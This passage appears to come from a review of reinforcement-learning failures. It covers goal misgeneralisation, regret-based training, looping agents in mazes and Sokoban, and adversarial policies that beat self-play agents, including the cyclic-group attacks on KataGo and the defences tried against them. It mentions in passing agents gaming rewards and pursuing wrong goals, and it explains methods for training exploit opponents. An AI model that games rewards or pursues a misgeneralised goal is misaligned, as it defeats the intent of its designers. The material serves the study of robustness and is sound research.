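The sum on the left is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over a list of possible rewards. The sum on the right is its probability if the agent is a device, which follows a fixed rule $d$ for responding to what it observes. The weights $\eta$ reflect how plausible each reward or rule seemed beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable if the agent is pursuing a reward than if it is a device.

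The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position were about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the goal explanation had a probability of only 7 per cent. The definition gave the expected answers, but the paths came from simple hand-written rules rather than trained networks. The devices were also very limited, observing only the kind of square directly ahead. A wider range of devices might explain some of the purposeful paths just as well.

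Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to use because it needs a sensible list of possible goals and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger games. They therefore rely on the CoinRun agent's behaviour to argue that it misgeneralises its goal. Whether an agent lacks skill or pursues the wrong goal still matters for choosing a remedy. An agent that falls into lava needs more practice, but the CoinRun agent could already cross the levels and needed to see the coin in other places.

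### Training on the worst case

Moving the coin in a few training levels works if the designers have already noticed the misleading cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way for the training procedure to find the useful levels itself, based on regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the best return that any policy could achieve there minus the return that $\pi$ achieves:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

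Ordinary training tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. Minimax regret training instead imagines an adversary that chooses the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ where the policy has the highest average regret, and looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Ordinary training barely penalises a wrong goal that matters in only one level in a thousand. If that level is a maze with the cheese away from the corner, an adversary choosing the training levels would pick it every time, because a mouse that always goes to the corner would get no reward there. The mouse would train on that maze until it learned to go to the cheese, and the adversary would then have to find another weakness.

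The adversary selects mazes for high regret. If it selected for low return instead, it could choose mazes where walls seal off the cheese. No policy can score in such a maze, so regret there is zero and the agent would learn nothing from it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of training prevents goal misgeneralisation if it works well enough. Their basic argument assumes that a policy can see the whole level, which means that some policy can play every level optimally, with no regret. If training finds a policy whose regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mixture of levels, its regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture it meets later. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

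A perfect adversary isn't available in practice, so the researchers tested two approximations on small grid games. Prioritised level replay stores levels where the agent seems to have high regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both methods require a value for the best possible return on a level, which the researchers either estimated from the highest return the agent had achieved there or calculated exactly with a program that solved the maze.

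The researchers used one game where cheese usually lay in the upper left corner, another where it usually lay on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of revealing levels, where the intended goal and the misleading one call for different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 per cent in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and 1 per cent in the dish game. In CoinRun 2 per cent was enough, so the share needed varies by game.

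In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were revealing. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. But with estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the best return it has achieved is a poor estimate of the best possible return. The estimated regret is therefore small in the levels where the agent most needs practice.

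The adversary must also be able to find or create revealing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original training set contained no revealing levels.

These methods also rely on the reward being correct in the rare levels, because they use it to calculate regret. They would not have helped in CoastRunners, where circling scored higher than racing, so an agent that raced normally would have had high regret.

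### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Minimax regret is meant to prevent agents from learning a wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict what it will pursue in new situations. Their agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. The training objects came in 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes.

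Brown and Young trained one PPO agent on each object. They then copied these agents and trained each copy on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

The agents had never had to choose between two objects during training, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The difference between two scores gives the chance that the agent prefers one object to the other, using the same formula that linked predicted rewards to an annotator's choices in the Atari feedback experiments. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted which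 object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

This is better evidence of consistent preferences than a single run past a coin, because one set of scores accounts for many choices. But a network that responds more strongly to some shapes than to others could produce the same ranking, so the result doesn't settle whether "goal" is the right word.

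Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem, but they tested only one pair of objects. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Whether shape or colour matters more may depend on the network and on which shapes and colours the agent has to choose between.

An agent trained on one object and then another still tended to favour features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the second object's new feature.

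Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with a list $w$ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where $\phi$ marks which colour and shape the object has. The matrix $S$ describes how readily agents learn each feature and how much they confuse it with others. The model then simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. The chance of reaching a lone object is $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$, and the model maximises

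$$J = p + \tau h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ measures how uncertain the outcome is and $\tau$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The slope of $J$ with respect to $v$ is $p(1-p)(1-\tau v)$, so training stops changing the numbers when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$.

A simplified example shows how this produces the observed effects. It assumes that agents learn all features equally easily and never confuse them, that every number starts at zero, and that training stops when the goal's value reaches 4.

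| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1 |

The first stage divides the value of 4 equally between red and cross. When the second stage begins, the red diamond already has a value of 2 because it is red, so only 2 more points are divided between red and diamond. Without the first stage, diamond would have reached 2. If the agent then chooses between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that it will prefer the cross, although it was trained most recently on a diamond.

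For the full model, Brown and Young added agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298. They fitted 57 parameters shared by all the agents. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the four alternative versions they tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it could also predict the preferences of agents with two.

One alternative model ignored the order of the training stages and did almost as well. Either order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, or the model does not yet capture its effect properly. Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each agent. The model adds up separate values for colour and shape, which suits these objects but may not work for goals that depend on how features combine.

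## Navigation mazes and Sokoban: walking in circles

An agent can keep moving without reaching any destination, even a wrong one like the mouse's corner of the maze, because its policy sends it back to a place it has just left. Unlike the boat's laps in CoastRunners, this circling earns no reward. But in the box-pushing game Sokoban, an agent sometimes walks in a circle and then solves the puzzle, so circling alone doesn't show that an agent has failed.

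### A trap made of two cells

In an invented example, an agent moves through a horizontal corridor one cell wide, always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Two adjacent cells in the middle are labelled A and B, with A on the left. The highest estimate is for moving right in A and for moving left in B, each by a small margin. Once the agent enters either cell, it moves back and forth between them until time runs out, even if it would play perfectly in every other cell.

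Accurate estimates could not produce this loop if the agent could reach a reward elsewhere. If $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ are the values of the best action in each cell, and the agent collects no reward on the way, the Bellman equation gives

$$V(A) = \gamma V(B) \quad \text{and} \quad V(B) = \gamma V(A), \quad \text{so} \quad V(A) = \gamma^2 V(A)$$

With a discount factor below 1, this holds only if $V(A)$ is zero. If the agent can reach a reward, the true value is above zero, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. As in the edited games of Amidar, nothing corrects the error during a test.

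Random actions offer a way out. Suppose the agent takes one action in ten at random, as DQN did for most of its training. Each of the four directions then comes up by chance with a probability of 0.025 per step. Only left leads out of A and only right leads out of B, so the agent has a 0.025 chance of leaving at each step. Its expected stay is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n \times 0.975^{\,n-1} \times 0.025 = \frac{1}{0.025} = 40 \text{ steps}$$

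About half of all stays end within 28 steps, but 8 per cent last more than 100.

This calculation assumes that one lucky move is enough to escape. If the estimates in the next cell on each side also point back towards the pair, the agent needs a second lucky move before it returns to the pair, and the average stay rises to 1,560 steps. Occasional random actions therefore free an agent quickly only if the trap is narrow.

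The disturbance that defeated the Brute would free the agent much faster. If the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, an agent that has just moved right into B will sometimes move right again and leave. The agent escapes after about four steps on average, so a test with that setting could easily miss the trap.

Enough memory can also help. A policy that receives only the current picture must treat every visit to A alike. DQN's four frames make little difference, because after a few trips the last four frames repeat too. A recurrent network has a longer memory, called a hidden state. This is a set of numbers that the network updates at every step and combines with the new picture to choose an action. The network can therefore act differently on its tenth visit to A than on its first. But if it never acts at random, and the same situation and hidden state occur together again,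 everything that follows will repeat.

A repeating hidden state is not always a sign of failure. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) studied networks that solve mazes by running the same calculation many times. Networks that were not explicitly trained to settle on a fixed answer sometimes ended up cycling through a series of internal states, even when they had solved the maze correctly. These networks do not move a character through the maze, so the cycle was only in the calculation.

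### Searching for mazes that defeat a good agent

Testing an agent on random mazes is a poor way to find the rare ones that trap it. If the agent always fails on one maze in 100,000 and solves all the others, its success rate is 99.999 per cent. A test on 1,000 random mazes has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one the agent fails.

In 2018, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues published *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, a deliberate search for mazes in which trained agents fail. The agents navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view, a task in which reinforcement-learning agents had recently reached human level on average. A program generated the mazes, much as CoinRun's generator builds its levels. The researchers then optimised the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail, and found surprisingly simple ones in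 which the agents could not find the goal.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways DeepMind searched for failures of this general kind. One method changes the test conditions to lower the agent's expected reward, using only the agent's rewards and no gradients. The evolution strategy behind the Q\*bert exploits also searched by total score, but it changed the agent, not the test. DeepMind's other method trains a separate model to predict which situations are likely to make the agent fail, and concentrates the testing there. According to Kohli and colleagues, such searches found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed altogether. In a two-player game, a trained opponent can search for failures.

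Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure rate. The search did find such mazes, and agents still often failed in them after the researchers removed many of the walls. Removing walls can't lengthen the shortest route to the goal, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the failures, as it was with the parked cars in Freeway. It remains possible, because an agent that sees only what is in front of it may use walls as landmarks.

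Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures carried over from one agent to another, even between networks of very different design. The trap in the corridor depends on small errors in one network's estimates, and a second network would probably make different errors. Failures that several agents share suggest a common cause. The training mazes may have been biased, for example by rarely including some kind of layout, or the agents may have all learned in a similar way that had a weakness.

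An agent that fails a maze may have gone back and forth between two places, or it may have explored nearly everything and missed one passage. The failure rate does not distinguish these cases. Random actions might help in the first case but would do little in the second, so a tester has to look at the agent's path before choosing a remedy. A worst-case search looks only for mazes where the agent does badly, so its results provide little information about how often the agent would meet such mazes in ordinary use.

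### Pacing in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Using random actions to stop an agent from walking in circles is therefore risky. If one action in ten is random, a 30-move solution contains three random moves on average, and any of them might make the level unsolvable.

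In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The network's design, taken from a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues, has three recurrent layers that run three times for every move. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

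Even after training, the agent sometimes paced, walking in a loop back to the same place without touching a box. On a set of medium-difficulty levels, the researchers recorded 13,702 cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. A four-step loop lowers the score by 0.4 points. Ignoring discounting, it still increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of the 10-point finishing reward by more than 4 percentage points. Training could therefore favour an occasional loop if the network does something useful during it.

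Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network was using the time to plan. To look for a plan, they trained a probe, a linear model that uses the hidden state to predict which way each box will move from each square. It predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also edited the hidden state to change the predicted direction. The agent's behaviour changed to match in 49 per cent of cases. Edits towards a push that would have left a box stuck against a wall tended not to work. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent.

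They then compared plans inside and outside cycles on hard levels, pairing each step in a cycle with a step at the same point in another game. The plan score in the table runs from 0 to 100. It falls when the probe predicts moves the agent does not make or misses moves the agent makes.

| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan score (at the start of the cycle, or at the matching step) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
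| Rise in plan score per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth in plan length per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The agent tended to pace when its plan was poor, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Both findings fit the planning explanation, but a poor plan also has more room to improve, and the pairing did not correct for that. The score also measures how well the plan matches what the agent later did, so a bad plan that the agent followed would score highly.

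### Giving the network time before it moves

Experiments that varied how much time the network had to compute provide better evidence. In a "thinking step", the network receives the same picture again and updates its hidden state, but its chosen action has no effect on the game. Guez and colleagues found that thinking steps at the start of a level helped the agent solve more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent, and that the rate declined slightly beyond 16 steps.

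The levels that needed the extra time usually had longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. That earned a quick point but could make the rest of the level impossible to solve.

Six thinking steps also removed about three quarters of the cycles that normally began in the first five steps. This is hard to explain if the agent was simply trapped, because a policy without memory would choose the same action after the wait as before it, and the loop would start six steps late. Only the hidden state could have changed during the wait, and that change was usually enough to prevent the cycle.

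The researchers also let the agent play normally until it was about to begin a cycle, then replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then followed the same route for 30 steps or more as it had after walking the cycle, so the network needed only the extra thinking time that the cycle provided. The median solution in the training set is 30 steps long.

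The original agent could not stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions with an extra action that did nothing. The penalty for this action ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 points, compared with 0.1 for a move. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents waited instead of walking in a loop, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. If the loops had been accidents, there would be little reason for waiting to replace them. However, the share of levels solved fell from 70 to 60 per cent across these versions. The researchers call these rates similar, but the drop leaves some doubt about whether the agents otherwise played alike.

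*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a few extra steps can matter to a Sokoban network. The study found that parts of the network's hidden state act as maps of future pushes, with separate maps for different directions. The network extends a planned route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and marks obstacles with negative values. Each calculation extends the route only to nearby squares, so a long route needs several rounds before the two ends meet. An agent that moves before then may be acting on an incomplete plan.

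### Telling a pause from a trap

The same Sokoban agent also circles after a wrong push has made a level unsolvable, and it continues until the time limit. The original agent can't stand still and every step carries the same penalty, so circling is then no worse than any other way of passing the time. The mistake was the earlier push. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded cycles that came after the agent had placed its last box, because their totals would otherwise have depended largely on each game's time limit.

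Some of the early cycles may be accidents as well. About a quarter of them remained after the six thinking steps, and in some cycles the plan improved no faster than it did elsewhere. So although most of the agent's circling seems to be planning, not all of it should be described that way.

The length of a loop can help show whether an agent is stuck or planning. An agent that escapes from the two-cell trap by chance has the same 2.5 per cent chance of leaving at every step. An agent that is using the time to plan should leave once its plan is good enough, so it should loop for longer on levels that need longer plans. It should also solve fewer levels if a tester prevents it from pausing.

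Replacing the loop with a wait is a more direct test, and it doesn't require interpreting the hidden state. A tester could try it on a maze agent with memory. If the agent takes the exit after waiting, it probably needed the time. If it goes straight back to circling, it may be trapped, but in a first-person maze, circling can also show the agent parts of the maze it hasn't seen, which waiting can't do. Sokoban avoids this problem because the agent sees the whole level from the start.

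Extra time doesn't help with every level. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers with a simpler output that could handle grids of any size, and left the recurrent layers unchanged. In a large public collection, the altered network solved 45 per cent of the levels that were no bigger than its training levels, but only 13 per cent of those that were bigger in both dimensions. The new output may have caused some of these failures, as it predicted the original network's actions with about 78 per cent accuracy on medium-difficulty levels.

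The researchers also built zig-zag levels that were long but otherwise straightforward. The altered network solved every one up to 15 squares on a side and failed at 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had. A person who could solve the 15-square level would have little trouble with one more row, so this looks like a capability failure.

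## Super Smash Bros. Melee and Go: ignoring a threat from an unfamiliar opponent

In a two-player game, unlike in a maze or a Sokoban level, an opponent helps decide which states come up and can lead the agent into situations it never met in training. Agents that beat expert human players have lost to very simple tactics, such as crouching at the edge of the stage in a fighting game or slowly surrounding a ring of stones in Go. These agents learned by self-play, which makes such gaps in training likely.

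### Why self-play leaves gaps

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. A copy is always about as strong as the agent, so the games are neither too hard nor too easy, and the opponents improve as the agent does. The method also needs no human experts.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters to train an agent against its past copies. Suppose one version of an agent always plays rock. The next version trains against it and learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Every version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no better than the first. If each version trains against a mixture of all the earlier ones, beating only the latest copy is no longer enough.

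Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out. This is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a fair game without draws, the distance from that ideal is the agent's exploitability:

$$E(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \min_{\pi'} W(\pi, \pi')$$

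Here $W(\pi,\pi')$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$. If $E$ is zero, no opponent can win more than half its games against the agent. Nobody can calculate $E$ for a game as large as Go, because the minimum covers every possible opponent. But finding one opponent that wins 97 per cent of its games against the agent is enough to prove that $E$ is at least 0.47.

Real self-play tests an agent against only a few of those opponents. Training removes any strategy that loses to the current copies, so the agent gets no more practice against it, even though the agent's network keeps changing. Other strategies never appear because every small step towards them loses. Self-play can therefore settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player but a very different opponent could win easily.

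### A crouching opponent in Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained agents that read the characters' positions, speeds and current moves from the game's memory and chose among 54 actions 30 times a second. An agent gained 1 point for knocking out its opponent and lost 1 for being knocked out. It also received small rewards and penalties for damage.

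Firoiu and colleagues first trained agents against the game's built-in opponent. The agents that learned action values, as DQN does, found a way to make the opponent kill itself. They stood near the edge, took the first hit of a two-part attack, and let the second part miss and carry the opponent off the stage. The researchers thought even low-level competitive players would beat these agents, which had only needed to defeat one fixed strategy.

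They then trained an agent by self-play against its own old versions, using a policy-gradient method related to PPO. It played only Captain Falcon, on one stage. After two weeks of training, they took it to two major tournaments. The published results cover ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The agent had more knockouts than deaths against each of them, with 65 knockouts and 36 deaths in total. Some of these matches were very short. The agent also reacted in 33 milliseconds, while a person takes over 200.

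One player found a simple way to beat the agent. When the player crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues don't report how often this worked. Unlike the suicides for points in Q\*bert, the fall lost the agent a point and gained it nothing, so it was not specification gaming and looks like a capability failure instead.

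Firoiu and colleagues suggest that the cause was a lack of variety in training. The agent had played only old copies of itself, so it had never faced such an odd strategy. They did not test this explanation, for example by adding crouching opponents to the training and changing nothing else.

Random exploration, at least, would almost never have produced such an opponent. The agents replaced 2 per cent of their chosen actions with random ones. If only one of the 54 actions keeps the character crouching, and the policy itself never picks it, the chance of crouching for a full second is

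$$\left(\frac{0.02}{54}\right)^{30} \approx 10^{-103}$$

Only a policy that favours crouching would produce an opponent that stays down, and self-play would probably have removed such a policy early because it loses to ordinary attacks.

Firoiu and colleagues later trained six agents, each with a different character, against one another. These agents did not behave as strangely. New agents trained against the six also found no similar trick, and the researchers tentatively considered the weakness solved. The result fits their explanation, but the characters and the training had changed along with the variety of opponents. Failing to find a weakness also doesn't prove that none exists, especially if nobody was looking for one.

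### Losing to an opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) deliberately searched for weaknesses in simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. They stopped the robots from learning any further, then trained new opponents to beat them.

Freezing one player turns a two-player game into a single-player one. Suppose the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$. The frozen agent's policy $\pi_\nu$ supplies the other action, $a_\nu$, and the next state follows from both:

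$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The frozen agent is part of the attacker's environment, so an ordinary method such as PPO can train the attacker to beat it. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the frozen agents' training, and earned a reward only for winning.

The clearest results came from You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacker, which was trained to play the blocker, never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually collapsed without being touched.

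To test whether the sight of the attacker was responsible, Gleave and colleagues made a runner that could not see its opponent, by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blind runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
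| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

As expected, the runner did worse when it could not see a normal opponent, but it became almost unbeatable when it could not see the attacker. This shows that the runner could reach the line, and that the attacker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed.

However, an unfamiliar opponent was usually harmless unless training had found the particular positions that made the agent fall. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or did nothing. These won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, though they won between 30 and 50 per cent in penalty kicks. The activity inside the frozen agents' networks was very unusual when they faced a trained attacker and almost as unusual when they faced random movement.

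In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One frozen agent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Attackers won less often against two other sumo agents and did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a four-legged opponent offers fewer ways to confuse the agent, because its position takes only 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. Four-legged robots are also harder to tip over, which could explain the difference just as well.

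A natural remedy is adversarial training, in which the agent practises against the attacks that beat it. After more training against the attacker, the runner lost to it only about 10 per cent of the time, but it had lost its ability to play a normal opponent. Mixing normal opponents into the training mostly prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved runners, which won at least as often as the original attacker had. The new attackers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original had made it collapse without contact, so the training may have removed the original weakness.

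### Liberties and rings in Go

The agents in these simulated sports played worse than people would, so perhaps stronger agents would have been harder to confuse. Researchers can test this idea in Go, where the best programs are far stronger than any human player.

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after a small bonus is added to White's score.

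In a hypothetical position, 16 black stones lie along the sides of a square five points wide. They form a ring, or cyclic group, around nine inner points. White has stones on all 20 points that touch the ring from outside, and Black can't capture any of them. White also has stones on eight of the nine inner points, including the centre. The ninth point is the only liberty of both the ring and White's eight inner stones.

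If it is Black's turn, Black can play on the ninth point and capture the eight white stones inside, which leaves the ring with plenty of room. If it is White's turn, White can play there and capture all 16 black stones.

A beginner who can count liberties should see the danger. In real games the ring is less regular and the capture takes more moves, but according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a human player could stop the typical attacks just as simply, by capturing the stones inside the ring first.

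### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network proposes likely moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before the program picks a move. The amount of search is measured in visits, each of which adds roughly one position to the tree. KataGo learned by self-play, training its network to imitate the moves that the search favored and to predict the winner.

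The attacker started with a random network and played against frozen versions of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to the network but could not see the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a program this strong and learn little, so it first played early versions of KataGo without search, then later versions, and finally versions with increasing amounts of search.

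The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and computer rules count every stone still on the board, even stones that human players would agree to remove. KataGo passed while such stones still stood in its territory, and lost. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

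They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker learned to capture cyclic groups. It also beat the unpatched version:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than any human when it searches with 4,096 visits per move. Searching with ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

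The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Ordinary amateurs could therefore beat an attacker that beat KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals. The attacker planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have weakened its play against them, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much.

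Another of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally let a professional beat anyone. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

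### How late KataGo detects the danger

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the end. The estimate then dropped sharply, often only one move before the attacker captured the ring. As in Amidar, the value estimate was far too high in an unfamiliar kind of state.

By then it was too late to save the stones. Wang and colleagues examined 25 games in which KataGo had used relatively little search and found that its last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The attacker in the second set had trained against deeper search and had probably learned to set traps that take more moves to complete.

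More search helped in some positions. In ten decisive positions, KataGo always chose a losing move with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. In five other positions, from games it had lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. The search relies on the network to select which continuations to explore, so if the network badly misjudges a position, the search may not explore the moves that would reveal the error.

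These positions might mislead KataGo for some reason other than the ring, so Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

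David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this kind struggle to judge whether cyclic groups are safe, and that such groups are normally very rare. Self-play would then provide little practice with them. KataGo is still trying to win, so this is closest to a capability failure, although it affects only one kind of judgement and the program continues to play well on the rest of the board.

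### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began adversarial training in December 2022. They started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions with cyclic groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the May 2023 version, trained this way, beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games even without search.

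A defence that stops an old attacker may still fail against one trained to beat it. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker's win rate rose to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo in the same way and developed two defences of their own.

In the first defence, an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. The defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

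The table shows how new attackers did with cyclic attacks. The last column compares the attacker's total training with the defender's.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
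| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The win rates show that more than a year of adversarial training had not removed the weakness. Their rise doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat, because each version faced a different attacker. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the figures may not apply to later ones.

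The December 2023 version was also vulnerable to what the researchers call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, enough search for KataGo to play at a superhuman level, but it did much worse when KataGo searched further. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and a newer cyclic one to the training. Even so, Tseng and colleagues trained the cyclic attacker that beat the May 2024 version.

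After the nine-round defence, the program, given some search, won more than 95 per cent of games against each attacker it had met. But the attackers kept changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. A human player would hardly notice the difference, and the correct response stays the same, yet the program's training on one variant did not carry over well to the next. An attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81 per cent of games at 512 search visits, after less than 5 per cent as much training as the program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, so the defence had some effect.

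That defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the defended program in 66 per cent of their games.

The transformer's result makes Wu's explanation less likely. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, but a player as weak as the attacker should almost never beat a program of that standard. After more training, the attacker won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The 467 per cent in the table is high only because the transformer had little training and the figure includes the original attacker's training. The extra training took less computing than training the transformer did.

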